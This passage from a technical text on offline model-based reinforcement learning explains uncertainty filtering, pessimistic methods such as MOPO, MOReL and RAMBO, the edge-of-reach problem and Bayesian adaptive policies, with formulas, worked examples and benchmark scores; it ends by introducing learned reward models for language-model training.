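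The comparison between HaWMPO and WoVR is weak. The rerun of WoVR did not retrain the world model and reached only 49.6% on the object-handling tasks, but WoVR's own paper reports 76.2% without retraining. On a real humanoid robot, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, WoVR in 29 and the original policy in 27. Chen and colleagues call these results preliminary, and the three-trial difference between HaWMPO and WoVR could easily be chance.

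### Discarding rollouts beyond the knowledge boundary

Liu and colleagues call the limit of the region where a world model's predictions are reliable its "knowledge boundary". They estimate it with five small networks attached to DreamerV3, each of which predicts the encoded form of the next image. They use the variance of these predictions, u, to give the agent a bonus for exploring uncertain places and to filter the imagined data from which the policy learns.

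Uncertainty normally rises during a rollout, so the filter keeps a running mean and standard deviation of uncertainty for each step. It flags a state if its uncertainty is more than two standard deviations above the mean for that step. If it flags at least 25% of a rollout's states, it discards the whole rollout. Using separate statistics for each step worked better than using one mean for all steps.

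The filter would probably miss the phantom doorway, because a 16-step rollout can contain three flagged states and still pass. If the room behind the wall is real and the robot knows it well, only the step through the doorway is uncertain. The filter is also relative, so if most rollouts are hallucinated by their tenth step, a hallucinated tenth step looks normal.

In the driving simulator, the agent travelled 502 metres on average, compared with 391 for DreamerV3. Its crashes were also more intense, scoring 3,064 against 2,449. On six simulated robot tasks, the average score rose from 456.5 to 607.9, and on four of five Atari games the agent scored highest of the methods compared. Liu and colleagues mostly chose tasks on which DreamerV3 does poorly, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere. In the driving task, exploration and filtering each helped alone and worked best together.

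### Using disagreement to choose what to repair

An agent that discards uncertain rollouts never learns what was in them. RENEW, which trains a world model on people's choices of the more realistic of two clips, uses disagreement to decide which clips to show. For clips A and B, the model's probability that the person will choose A is

1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A)))

where ℓ is the log of the probability that the model assigns to the clip. Suppose the model gives a 90% chance to passing through the wall and 10% to stopping. It then puts a 90% chance on the person choosing the clip that goes through the wall. When the person chooses the other one, training shifts probability towards stopping.

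The experiments used an ensemble of three models and single-step clips. After each round of comparisons, the program recalculates their disagreement and picks new starting states, choosing more uncertain states more often. On a small sliding-tile puzzle, 100,000 comparisons starting from states chosen this way cut the prediction error from 1.32 to 0.21, compared with 0.42 for the same number from randomly chosen states.

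In Sokoban, a box-pushing game, random selection raised the model's error from 0.038 to 0.043, while targeted selection lowered it to 0.026. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that updates based on inaccurate imagined steps can overwrite correct predictions, and that targeting avoids this by concentrating on states where the model is probably wrong anyway. The advantage of targeting shrank in larger mazes, from 4.0 percentage points of accuracy on a 10 by 10 grid to 1.7 on a 20 by 20 grid.

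RENEW also tends to miss errors that its whole ensemble shares. A person would see at once that a robot can't drive through a wall, but if all three networks confidently predict a doorway there, RENEW will rarely query the person about it.

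## Pessimism: penalising or assuming the worst of what is unknown

An agent that knows where its model is uncertain can be pessimistic, valuing uncertain plans below their expected worth. Suppose the robot estimates that its usual route is worth 5 and the phantom doorway 10, and an ensemble gives these estimates uncertainties of 0.2 and 4. The robot subtracts twice the uncertainty from each estimate. The usual route then scores 5 − 0.4 = 4.6 and the doorway scores 10 − 8 = 2, so the robot keeps to its route.

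Upper confidence bounds add a bonus for uncertainty instead of a penalty, which makes sense only if the agent can learn from a failed attempt. Most research on pessimism is therefore about offline reinforcement learning, where the agent cannot do so.

### The basic guarantee

Let J(π) be the true value of a policy π, Ĵ(π) its value according to the model, and u(π) the penalty, including any weight. Suppose the penalty is always at least as large as the model's error, so that Ĵ(π) is never more than u(π) away from J(π). The agent chooses the policy π̂ with the highest penalised score, Ĵ − u. Then for every policy π,

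J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − u(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π) − u(π) ≥ J(π) − 2u(π)

The left-hand inequality holds because the model overestimates the value of π̂ by at most u(π̂). The middle one holds because π̂ has the highest penalised score, and the right-hand one because the model underestimates the value of π by at most u(π). The true value of π̂ is therefore at least the highest value of J(π) − 2u(π) among the available policies.

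An agent that maximises Ĵ without the penalty has a weaker guarantee, J(π) − u(π) − u(π̂). This guarantee also depends on the uncertainty of π̂, the policy the agent picks, and the optimizer's curse tends to make it pick an uncertain one. With the penalty, only the uncertainty of the comparison policy π matters. The agent will therefore do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if the model is very wrong about many bad policies.

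The guarantee is weak if every good policy is uncertain. If the only worthwhile room is behind an unfamiliar door, J(π) − 2u(π) for a policy that goes through it may be lower than the value of staying put.

### MOPO: a penalty at every uncertain step

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract the penalty from the reward at each imagined step:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) estimates the model's error at that step, and λ is the penalty weight. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on the reduced rewards, so penalties add up along a rollout. If γ is 1 and each step of a familiar route has an uncertainty of 0.01, a 20-step route has a total uncertainty of 0.2. A 400-step route has a total of 4, the same as the single step through the doorway.

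The theory also gives a value for λ. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no state is worth more than the effective horizon, h = 1 / (1 − γ). If the model assigns a share u of the probability to the wrong next states, that step can distort the policy's estimated value by at most γhu, before discounting for when the step occurs. Setting λ to γh makes the total penalty at least as large as the total error, as the guarantee requires. At γ = 0.99 this weight is 99, so a 1% error removes 0.99 from a reward that can't exceed 1. In practice, designers tune λ.

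The theory also requires that u never be smaller than the true error, which nobody can check from the data alone. Yu and colleagues used the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicted, and acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. The estimate also penalises randomness in the world, because networks that agree about the sticking latch still each predict a spread of outcomes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MOPO-style methods as typically using disagreement within the ensemble instead, with the aim that the model does not "hallucinate profitable transitions in unknown regions".

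Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on 12 datasets from D4RL, a collection of logs from simulated robots. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. MOPO averaged 36.7, while MBPO, the Dyna-style method it builds on, has no penalty and averaged 23.5. MOPO beat MBPO on 11 of the 12 datasets. It was weaker on logs from a single half-trained policy, perhaps because those logs contain too little variety for the model to generalise well.

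The penalty still allows the agent to go beyond the behaviour in the logs. In one test, the logs came from a robot learning to run, but the researchers changed the reward to favour jumping. The best logged episode scored 1,809 under the new reward, while MOPO averaged 4,017 and MBPO 2,971. In another test, a four-legged robot had to run at an angle instead of straight ahead, and MOPO averaged 2,531 against 14 for MBPO.

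*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* reports a recent test of a MOPO-style method on a simulated four-legged robot. Without a penalty, the policy collected more imagined reward but visited more uncertain states. A larger penalty lowered the imagined reward and brought it closer to performance in the simulator.

### MOReL: stopping at the edge of the known

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, divide all pairs of states and actions into known and unknown. They then change the model as follows:

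- After a known pair, the model predicts the next state and reward as usual.
- After an unknown pair, the model sends the agent to an extra state called HALT.
- In HALT, the agent receives a reward of −κ at every step and can never leave.

R-MAX makes the same division but sends the agent to an imaginary state with the highest possible reward. In MOReL's theory, κ is the size of the largest reward, so no real outcome can be worse than HALT. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.9, HALT has a value of −10.

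In the theory, a pair counts as known only if the designer can guarantee that the model's error there is small. The practical version trains four networks and marks a pair as unknown if any two of their predictions differ by more than a threshold.

How much the agent loses depends on how soon the best policy would take an unknown step. Suppose the planner is perfect, the starting states are known and the model is exact on known pairs. The loss is then at most

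2R / (1 − γ) × E[γᵀ]

where R is the size of the largest reward and T is the number of steps before the best policy first takes an unknown one. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is about 181 if that happens after ten steps, which is close to the largest loss possible. If it happens after 500 steps, the limit is only 1.3. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that in some worlds no offline method can do much better, because the logs don't contain the information it would need.

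MOReL averaged 64.4 on the 12 D4RL datasets. CQL, which has no world model and lowers the estimated values of actions outside the data, averaged 54.9. A more direct test of pessimism compared the same planner with and without HALT. Without it, the policy at first did about as well as earlier offline methods, but on three of the four robots its performance could fall quickly after a few hundred rounds of improvement. With HALT, learning was steady, and the policy's value in the model never substantially exceeded its real value.

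However, these results may not test the method exactly as published. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that the HALT state doesn't appear in the researchers' code, and that the penalty for halting differs significantly between the code and the paper. The experiments therefore support cutting off uncertain rollouts more clearly than they support the published HALT construction.

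Whether halting a rollout is pessimistic depends on the reward that follows. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar construction but ends the rollout with a reward of 0 instead of a large negative one. This is pessimistic if the agent would otherwise have earned a positive reward. But if the robot loses 1 for every step of its errand, halting spares it further losses, which gives it a reason to enter unknown states.

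MOReL's threshold and MOPO's penalty treat plan length differently. In MOReL, a familiar route of 400 steps incurs no penalty if every step is below the threshold, but a single step above it ends the plan. Yu and colleagues argue that MOPO's softer penalty has the advantage of letting an agent take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers a framework that can combine the two methods.

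### Planning against the worst model in a set

Instead of subtracting a penalty, the designer can collect a set P of plausible models and judge each policy by the one in which it does worst:

π̂ = arg max over π of [ min over p in P of J(π, p) ]

This is a robust Markov decision process. If the true world is in the set, a policy's true value is at least its worst-case value. The agent's true value is then at least as high as the worst-case value of any policy, so if some policy does well in every plausible model, the agent will also do well in the true world.

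An ensemble can serve as the set. When three of the robot's five networks predict the doorway and two predict a wall, a planner that averages over them, like PETS, still drives into the wall. A robust planner uses the worst network's score for the doorway, which is 0, and takes the usual route.

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*, use the worst network at every update. Leaving out a term that keeps each new policy close to the previous one, the update is

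Q(s, a) ← r + γ min over k of Eₖ[ V(s′) ]

where Eₖ is the average over network k's predictions. On the 12 D4RL datasets for a running robot and a hopping robot, which overlap only partly with those used for MOPO, the method had the highest average score of eight methods on four.

Taking the minimum makes larger ensembles more pessimistic. Suppose a door is real, but each network independently has a 20% chance of mistaking it for a wall. At least one of five networks will make that mistake about 67% of the time, and at least one of 50 almost always will.

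The update is easy to compute because it picks the worst network separately for each state and action. But this can combine errors that could never occur together. Suppose the robot knows that exactly one of two doors is locked, but not which. It can always get through by trying both. A planner that assumes the worst about each door separately will treat both as locked and reject this plan. Researchers call sets that allow such combinations rectangular, and Lin and colleagues warn that they can be overly conservative in problems with many dimensions.

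### RAMBO: training the model against the agent

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, look for the worst model by training one. The set contains every model p that stays close to the best-fitting model p̂ on the logged steps:

average over the data of TV(p̂, p)² ≤ ξ

TV is the total variation distance, and ξ is the allowed difference. The limit applies only to logged steps, so elsewhere the model can predict anything. Finding the exact worst model in this set is difficult, so RAMBO trains the model to minimise

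λV̂(π) − (the average log-probability of the data)

where V̂(π) is the current policy's value in the model. The first term makes the policy do worse, and the second keeps the model consistent with the logs.

Before this adversarial training, the model learns from the logs in the usual way. Then the program repeats three steps:

1. It generates short rollouts from logged states.
2. It updates the policy on real and imagined data to raise its value.
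3. It updates the model to lower that value while still fitting the logs.

The method therefore needs no estimate of uncertainty.

The loss is the objective behind *Optimistic World Models* with the sign of the value term reversed. Its effect on the latch that opens on half of all pushes, with a room worth 10 behind it, depends on how often the logs include a push on it. With λ at 0.0003, the value used in most of RAMBO's experiments, the formula lowers the fitted chance that the latch opens to about 14% if only one logged step in a thousand is a push on it. If every logged step is a push on it, the chance stays just below 50%. The exact figures would differ in RAMBO, which rescales values during training. The logs contain no attempt at the phantom doorway, so training can make the model predict a wall there without fitting the logs any worse. This may fail if the network doesn't distinguish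 the doorway from real doors in the logs.

RAMBO averaged 68.9 on the 12 D4RL datasets, and 57.9 without adversarial training. But on some datasets it did best with adversarial training turned off (λ = 0). For each dataset, Rigter and colleagues tested three settings in the simulator and reported the best, which a designer with only offline data couldn't do. When they chose the settings from the training data alone, the average was 65.5.

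All these methods did badly on six tasks in which a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze. RAMBO averaged 11, and MOPO and MOReL scored 0. Implicit Q-Learning, which has no world model, averaged 63. Rigter and colleagues suggest that agents with world models may be too aggressive and collide with walls. If so, these forms of pessimism don't reliably prevent the kind of mistake the robot makes at the phantom doorway.

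RAMBO is also hard to tune. In *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) varied λ on a dataset from the running robot. Raising λ from 0.0003 to 0.005 made no clear difference to the estimated values, but at 0.05 the estimates diverged to very negative numbers, and at 0.1 training collapsed.

Their alternative, ROMI, trains the model to predict next states whose value is close to

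min V(ŝ), over all states ŝ within a distance ξ of the logged next state

Suppose a logged step leaves the robot 10 cm from a ledge. With ξ at 15 cm, the worst nearby state is over the edge, so the model learns to predict an outcome almost as bad. In the middle of a corridor, nearby states have similar values, so the same ξ changes little. The designer can therefore adjust caution more directly than with λ.

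### Current scores

Methods have improved considerably since these early results. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, published in 2026, lists averages on the same 12 D4RL tasks. Two pessimistic methods, VIPO and SUMO, have the highest averages, at 83.6 and 81.5. RAMBO is still at 68.9. The paper's own method, which uses no penalty, averages 80.1.

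MOPO averages 70.3 in this list, but Rigter and colleagues had reported only about 34 for it. A gap that large for a single method suggests that implementation and tuning matter at least as much as the form of pessimism, so the scores are poor evidence that one form is better than another.

### What the data have to cover

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, study a method that works backwards from the last step of a task. At each step t, it estimates an action's value and subtracts a penalty Γ:

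Q̂(s, a) = (estimate of r + V̂(s′)) − Γ(s, a)

It then limits the result to between 0 and the most the agent could still earn, and chooses the action with the highest value. The penalty has to be at least as large as the estimation error for every state, action and step at once, with high probability. When it is, the agent's loss compared with the best policy is at most

2 × (the expected sum of Γ(s, a) along the best policy's path)

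This is the basic guarantee again, with the penalty added up over the steps the best policy would really take.

Jin and colleagues split an offline agent's loss into parts, two of which come from estimation errors. "Intrinsic uncertainty" comes from errors along the best policy's path, and no method can remove it without more data. "Spurious correlation" comes from errors along the path the agent chooses, which it may have chosen because of those errors. This second part is the optimizer's curse, and a valid penalty removes it from the upper bound on the loss.

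For example, suppose the logs contain 100 trips along a route with an average reward of 5 and one trip along each of 100 other routes, all with an average reward of 3. Single-trip rewards on each route have a standard deviation of 1, so the estimate for the familiar route has a standard error of 0.1, while the estimate for each of the others has a standard error of 1. The highest estimate among the unfamiliar routes is about 5.5 on average, and an agent without a penalty picks an unfamiliar route about 90% of the time.

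A penalty of four standard errors covers the errors of all 101 estimates at once with a probability above 99%. The familiar route then scores about 4.6 and the best-looking alternative about 1.5. The guarantee limits the loss to 0.8, twice the familiar route's penalty, however poor the data on the other routes are.

Coverage measures how well the data represent what a policy does. A common way to express it is the ratio

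C(π) = max over s and a of d(s, a) / ρ(s, a)

where d(s, a) is the share of the policy's steps that it spends taking action a in state s, and ρ(s, a) is the share of the data from that state and action. If the best policy takes 10% of its steps at one junction, and only 1% of the data come from those steps, C is at least 10. If the data contain no example of a step the policy needs, C is infinite.

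With pessimism, the data need to cover only one good policy, whereas earlier theory usually required them to cover every policy the agent might consider. In the guarantee that Rigter and colleagues cite for RAMBO's approach, the limit on the loss grows with the square root of a coverage coefficient that can't exceed C. Jin and colleagues show for a class of problems called linear Markov decision processes that, if the data cover the best policy well, the limit shrinks with the square root of the number of logged episodes, so four times as many episodes halve it. They also prove that no method can improve on this limit in the worst case for this class by more than factors that depend on the size of the problem.

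The quality of the logs also matters in practice. MOReL's four-legged robot scored 3,663 with logs from a partly trained policy and 1,001 with the same amount of data from random actions.

In the simplest version of Jin and colleagues' method, where the agent treats every state and action separately, the penalty is

Γ(s, a) = β / √(N(s, a) + 1)

where N(s, a) is the number of times the action appears in the data and β sets the overall scale. An untried action gets the full penalty β, and one tried 99 times gets a tenth of it. This penalty comes from counting data, so it doesn't depend on whether a neural network knows that it is uncertain.

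### When the model is confidently wrong

Suppose the ensemble wrongly gives the phantom doorway an uncertainty of 0.5 instead of 4. With a weight of 2, the doorway scores 10 − 1 = 9, more than the usual route's 4.6, so the robot drives into the wall. The doorway is really worth 0, so the penalty of 1 is smaller than the error of 10 and the guarantee no longer applies.

Even the earlier penalty of 8 was smaller than the error. The robot still chose correctly because the penalty only had to bring the doorway's score below the usual route's. Pessimism can therefore work when its formal condition fails, but it is not guaranteed to.

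A larger weight doesn't solve the problem, because it also lowers the score of the usual route. When the doorway's uncertainty is 4, any weight above about 1.3 keeps the robot on its usual route. When the doorway's uncertainty is 0.5, the weight has to be above 16.7, and the usual route then scores less than 1.7. If the robot could also earn a guaranteed reward of 2 by staying where it is, it would never set out.

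The other methods can fail here too. If MOReL's threshold is 1, the doorway counts as known and keeps its full score of 10. If all five networks predict a doorway, even the most pessimistic prediction includes it. A penalty based on counts would be large, because the robot has never tried this doorway, but only if the method counts it separately from other doors. If the designer's description of a state doesn't distinguish real doors from door-coloured walls, every trip through a real door also lowers the penalty for driving into the wall.

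## What uncertainty penalties correct and what they cost

The usual justification for an uncertainty penalty is model error. If that is why penalties help, a more accurate model should need a smaller penalty and a perfect model should need none. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by giving offline agents a perfect model, and the agents did far worse on most of the datasets.

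### Agents that fail with a perfect model

MOPO and many of its successors follow MBPO in training the policy and its value function on a mixture of logged steps and short imagined rollouts. Sims and colleagues kept this setup but replaced the learned model with the simulator itself. Using the true dynamics involves no model uncertainty, so every penalty based on it is zero and the methods become identical.

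The comparison was with MOBILE, a strong pessimistic method that penalises disagreement about what an action is worth. On five of nine D4RL datasets, switching to the true dynamics lowered the score by 84% to 96%. On one dataset for a two-legged walking robot, the score fell from 115.2 to 7.7. For the running robot, two scores barely changed and one fell by 22%, so the paper's phrase "completely fail" is too strong there. But on the standard account, a perfect model shouldn't have lowered the score for any robot.

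### Values that training never corrects

The cause is the length of the rollouts, which lasted one or five steps in these experiments. Designers keep them short so that model errors can't build up.

To see the problem, suppose four states lie along a corridor in the order A, B, C, D. The logs contain only A and B, and each rollout lasts two steps. A rollout from A goes through B to C, and one from B goes through C to D. Training then updates A's value from B's, B's from C's, and C's from D's. No rollout takes a step from D, so training never updates D's value.

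D is an edge-of-reach state, meaning that some policy can reach it at the last step of a rollout but none can reach it earlier. Any error in the estimate of D's value spreads back to C, B and A, as false value did from the border squares in BorderWorld. But D is a real state, and the model predicted it correctly.

The error can grow, so it can do more damage than a fixed error would. When a neural network raises its estimate for C, it tends to raise its estimates for similar states, including D. Suppose γ is 0.9 and D's estimate always stays 20% above C's. If we ignore rewards, each update multiplies C's estimate by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so after 100 updates it is about 2,200 times as large. An offline agent can't go to D to find out its actual value, as an online agent could.

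The policy also learns to head for the edge, because the values there are the most inflated. Sims and colleagues observed this in a toy environment where the agent moves around a plane. They used the true dynamics, with ten-step rollouts instead of full 30-step episodes. Performance improved at first. Then the policy began to aim for places whose values training had never corrected, and it ended up ignoring the reward and heading for an arbitrary point at the edge. Supplying the correct values for just the edge-of-reach states, 0.4% of the states in training, solved the problem completely.

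### Why model exploitation doesn't explain the explosion

These experiments show that short rollouts can ruin an agent even when the model has no errors. To find out whether short rollouts also caused the failures of agents that used a learned model, Sims and colleagues looked at the rewards those agents collected.

Without a penalty, the estimated values on one walking-robot dataset grew past 10¹⁰. With a discount factor of 0.99, a value can be at most 100 times the largest reward per step, so false rewards would have to be around 10⁸ to explain this. The model's rewards stayed below 10 and were no higher than the real ones. For the walking robot, both averaged 3.96 per step.

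This rules out false rewards as the source of the explosion, but not wrongly predicted states, which can have inflated values without giving any reward. The values also exploded in the toy world, where the dynamics were perfect, so wrong predictions aren't needed to explain the explosion.

Uncertainty penalties probably helped partly by accident. A model tends to be more uncertain far from the logs, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be, so penalizing uncertain steps makes those states less attractive to the agent. On three datasets, MOPO's penalty had correlations of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 with a measure that identifies edge-of-reach states, which is consistent with this explanation, though the overlap is only moderate.

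### Pessimism about values instead of the model

The remedy that Sims and colleagues propose is called Reach-Aware Value Learning, or RAVL. It trains an ensemble of value functions, usually ten, and updates each of them towards the lowest estimate of the next state:

Qₙ(s, a) ← r + γ min over i of Qᵢ(s′, π(s′))

If the ten functions' estimates of D's value range from 2 to 12, the update for C uses 2, the lowest. Where training does correct the values, the estimates are mostly similar, so taking the minimum changes little. RAVL also includes a term that keeps the functions from becoming too alike.

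The table gives average scores over three datasets for each robot.

| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopping | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walking | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

With a learned model, RAVL does slightly worse than MOBILE overall. Its advantage is that it keeps working when the model improves.

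The results also mean that a high D4RL score is weak evidence that a penalty would protect an agent from a badly wrong model. Learned models of these robots are accurate over a few steps, so a penalty can score well mainly by lowering values at the edge.

Sims and colleagues accept that model error may matter more in other settings, and that designers can combine RAVL with a penalty. They added one on a benchmark where agents learn from camera images, because it improved the results. RAVL alone wouldn't stop the robot from heading for the phantom doorway if the room behind it were real and familiar, because the room's estimated value would be correct.

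### An option missing from the logs

Uncertainty penalties also make an agent pass up good options. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a pessimistic policy avoids regions with little data "even if the true value in those regions might be high".

An offline agent may not have to accept this. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the agent's policy still interacts with the real environment after training. A policy with memory can respond to what happens there without further training. The robot could hit the phantom doorway once, remember the collision and take its usual route from then on.

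Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, describe what such an agent should maximise. It starts from a posterior, which assigns a probability to each plausible model m given the data, and looks for the policy with the highest average value:

max over π of E[ J(π, m) ]

A robust planner would use the lowest value of J instead of the average. The best policy generally depends on what has happened so far, because the agent can't observe which model is true. Ghosh and colleagues show that a pessimistic policy without memory can do arbitrarily badly by this measure.

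*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, by Ni, Derman and colleagues, illustrates the difference with a two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines, or "arms". The agent gets 100 pulls. Each pull of arm 0 has a 50% chance of paying 1. The logs contain no pulls of arm 1, so it might be better or worse than arm 0.

An ensemble trained on these logs disagreed roughly ten times as much about arm 1 as about arm 0. With a large enough penalty, the pessimistic agent always pulls arm 0 and averages 0.5 per pull, however good arm 1 is. The Bayesian agent has no penalty and trains on many imagined bandits, some with a good arm 1 and some with a bad one, so it learns to test arm 1 before it commits to an arm. In tests, it earned slightly less than the pessimistic agent when arm 1 was worse than arm 0, and much more when arm 1 was better.

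A short test of arm 1 can gain the agent much more than it can lose. Suppose every payout rate for arm 1 is equally likely. The agent pulls arm 1 ten times and stays with it only if it pays at least six times. On average it earns about 60, compared with 50 for an agent that never tries arm 1 and 62.5 for one that knows the better arm from the start. If arm 1 never pays, the agent gets 45, and if arm 1 always pays, it gets 100. As with the robot's first try at the doorway, the test is worthwhile because many attempts remain afterwards.

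### Is pessimism ever the best rule?

If the agent's beliefs are right, a penalty can't improve its average result. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves this for one-off decisions, where choosing the action with the highest average reward under the posterior does at least as well, on average, as any other rule, including a pessimistic one. The same Bayesian correction removes the optimizer's curse, and in both cases it depends on a good posterior, which a neural network ensemble may not provide.

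*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) shows that suitably adjusted pessimistic and optimistic rules are both optimal in the worst case for bandits, so protection against the worst case is not a reason to prefer pessimism there. Their worst-case loss depends on how rarely the logs include the least-tried arm. Pessimistic rules do badly when that arm is the best one, and optimistic rules when it is a poor one. The case for pessimism is stronger when the logs are known to cover a good policy, as in the guarantee by Jin and colleagues.

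### NEUBAY on 33 datasets

Ni and colleagues apply the Bayesian approach to simulated robots with a method called NEUBAY, for "neutral Bayesian". It trains 128 models and keeps the 100 that do best on held-out data. Each rollout uses a single model throughout, and the policy has a memory, so it can learn to recognise which model it is in. Rollouts stop when the ensemble becomes too uncertain, rather than at a fixed length, and the method does not penalise the rewards.

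Long rollouts need a model whose errors don't explode. NEUBAY normalises the network's internal features at each step, which limits how far one prediction can move the state. The predicted state can then drift at most in proportion to the number of steps. The worst errors exploded in 16 of 18 tests without this normalisation and in none with it.

NEUBAY beat the previous best average score on seven of the 33 datasets. Three of these gains were statistically significant, and three were smaller than one point. One of the larger gains was on logs from a half-trained walking robot, where the best score rose from 95.5 to 106.4.

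On average, however, the best pessimistic methods scored higher than NEUBAY. The gap was small on the 12 D4RL datasets for running, hopping and walking robots. On NeoRL, a similar benchmark with less varied logs, NEUBAY averaged 64.7 and the best pessimistic method 73.3. On the six tasks in which a four-legged robot navigates a maze, NEUBAY averaged 28.9, compared with 64.9 for the method in Park and Lee's *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Lower Expectile Q-Learning* (2024). That method gives overestimates more weight than underestimates when it fits its values.

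Ni and colleagues grouped the datasets by how well the logged behaviour performed and how much variety it contained:

| Logged data | Datasets | NEUBAY best, or statistically level with the best |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

The researchers also added penalties of different sizes to NEUBAY itself, which is a fairer test than comparing separate methods. On the 12 D4RL datasets, small penalties barely changed the average score, while the largest lowered it from 80.1 to 57.4. Heavy penalties lowered scores most on low-quality data. But on one set of logs from a half-trained hopping robot, a modest penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Scores on two other datasets also rose a lot, and each needed a different penalty weight. A designer with only the logs would find it hard to choose the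 right weight. NEUBAY has a similar problem, because the researchers tuned two of its own settings for each dataset in the true environment, as is common in the field.

The bandit suggests that NEUBAY should benefit from remembering what it has tried. But on the running, hopping and walking tasks it did about as well without a memory, with its average falling from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL and rising from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL. On the four mazes where NEUBAY had any success, removing the memory lowered the average from 43.2 to 1.3. Most of the results with these robots are therefore weak evidence about learning after deployment, and better evidence that an agent can manage without a penalty if its rollouts are long enough.

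### How long rollouts reduce overestimation

Suppose a rollout lasts H steps. The estimated value of its first action is then

r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r̂_H + γᴴ Q(last state)

An edge-of-reach state introduces error through the last term, whose weight, γᴴ, shrinks as the rollout gets longer. If the last state's value is 100 too high and γ is 0.99, the first state's estimate is about 95 too high with a rollout of five steps, 53 with 64 steps, 7.6 with 256 and 0.6 with 512. Longer rollouts also make the estimate depend more on rewards predicted by the model, so they help only if those predictions are reasonably accurate.

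NEUBAY's rollouts were often very long. On 21 of the 23 tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps. When Ni and colleagues stopped rollouts sooner, usually within ten steps, the average score on the 12 D4RL datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the estimated values rose far above the policies' actual returns. A fixed length of 256 steps was often competitive but did worse overall than stopping according to uncertainty.

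NEUBAY still has one mild form of caution. Its updates use the lower of two value estimates drawn from an ensemble of ten. Replacing this part with standard SAC lowered the D4RL average to about 70, a much smaller drop than short rollouts caused.

### Why this doesn't contradict the case for short horizons

The safe horizon limits the effective horizon, not the rollout length, and NEUBAY's effective horizon stays at 100 (γ = 0.99) however long its rollouts are. The safe-horizon theory compares exact values, so it leaves out the bootstrapping errors that long rollouts reduce. Long rollouts also don't remove the limit, because if the model ranks two policies wrongly at γ = 0.99, better value estimates won't correct the ranking.

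Experiments have also supported short rollouts. *Revisiting Model-based Value Expansion* (2022) found that, with a learned model, rollouts longer than three or five steps hurt performance on all but one task. Even with a perfect model, the benefit of longer rollouts levelled off. But those agents were learning online, where real experience can correct inflated values, and their rollouts had a fixed length whether or not the model was reliable. Offline agents without a penalty have more overestimation to remove. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes a dilemma in which short rollouts accumulate errors from repeated bootstrapping and long ones accumulate errors from the model.

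Ignoring everything after the last imagined step would avoid bootstrapping, but it changes the task. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example where the policy that earns the most reward over H steps is not the best one for an episode of H + 3 steps.

Pessimistic agents can also use long rollouts. *ADM-v2* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) ran rollouts for whole episodes and reported the best results to date on both D4RL and NeoRL. According to Ni and colleagues, ADM-v2 uses an uncertainty penalty, and very long rollouts could lower its performance when the penalty was light. A strong penalty discourages the agent from exploiting errors late in a rollout, while NEUBAY has to end its rollouts before it reaches them.

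### When to be cautious

If the logged behaviour is poor, an agent has little to lose by departing from it. If the behaviour is good but the logs contain little variety, the agent has less to gain, and the models have less data about what happens elsewhere. This fits NEUBAY's weak results on narrow data, although pessimism can fail there too, as in the mazes, where adding a penalty to NEUBAY made its results much worse. The designer can judge the quality of the behaviour from the logged rewards. Coverage is harder to judge because it depends on which states a good policy would need to visit.

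The Bayesian agent also needs to survive its experiments. Suppose that arm 1 ends the game the first time it fails to pay. If every payout rate is equally likely, the agent has a 50% chance of surviving one pull. Trying arm 1 once and then returning to arm 0 earns about 25 on average, while never trying it earns 50. The Bayesian agent would therefore avoid arm 1 even without an uncertainty penalty, as long as its models include the danger. If none of them does, it will test arm 1 as before, and the first pull may end the game.

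Even with accurate beliefs, averaging can justify a small risk of disaster. If there is a 1% chance that arm 1 is dangerous in this way, the expected gain of about 10 from testing it far outweighs the expected loss of about half a point. A robust planner whose set of models includes the dangerous version would not test the arm. The designer of a car or a medical treatment may prefer that choice, especially if the reward function doesn't fully reflect how bad a disaster would be. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest bringing back uncertainty penalties where safety is critical.

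## False peaks in learned reward models

MOPO and its successors mostly guard against wrong predictions of the next state. In language-model training, the next state is rarely the problem, because it is the text so far plus the next piece. The reward is harder to specify, because no formula measures how good an answer is. Developers therefore train a reward model, a network that scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, and then search for answers with high scores.

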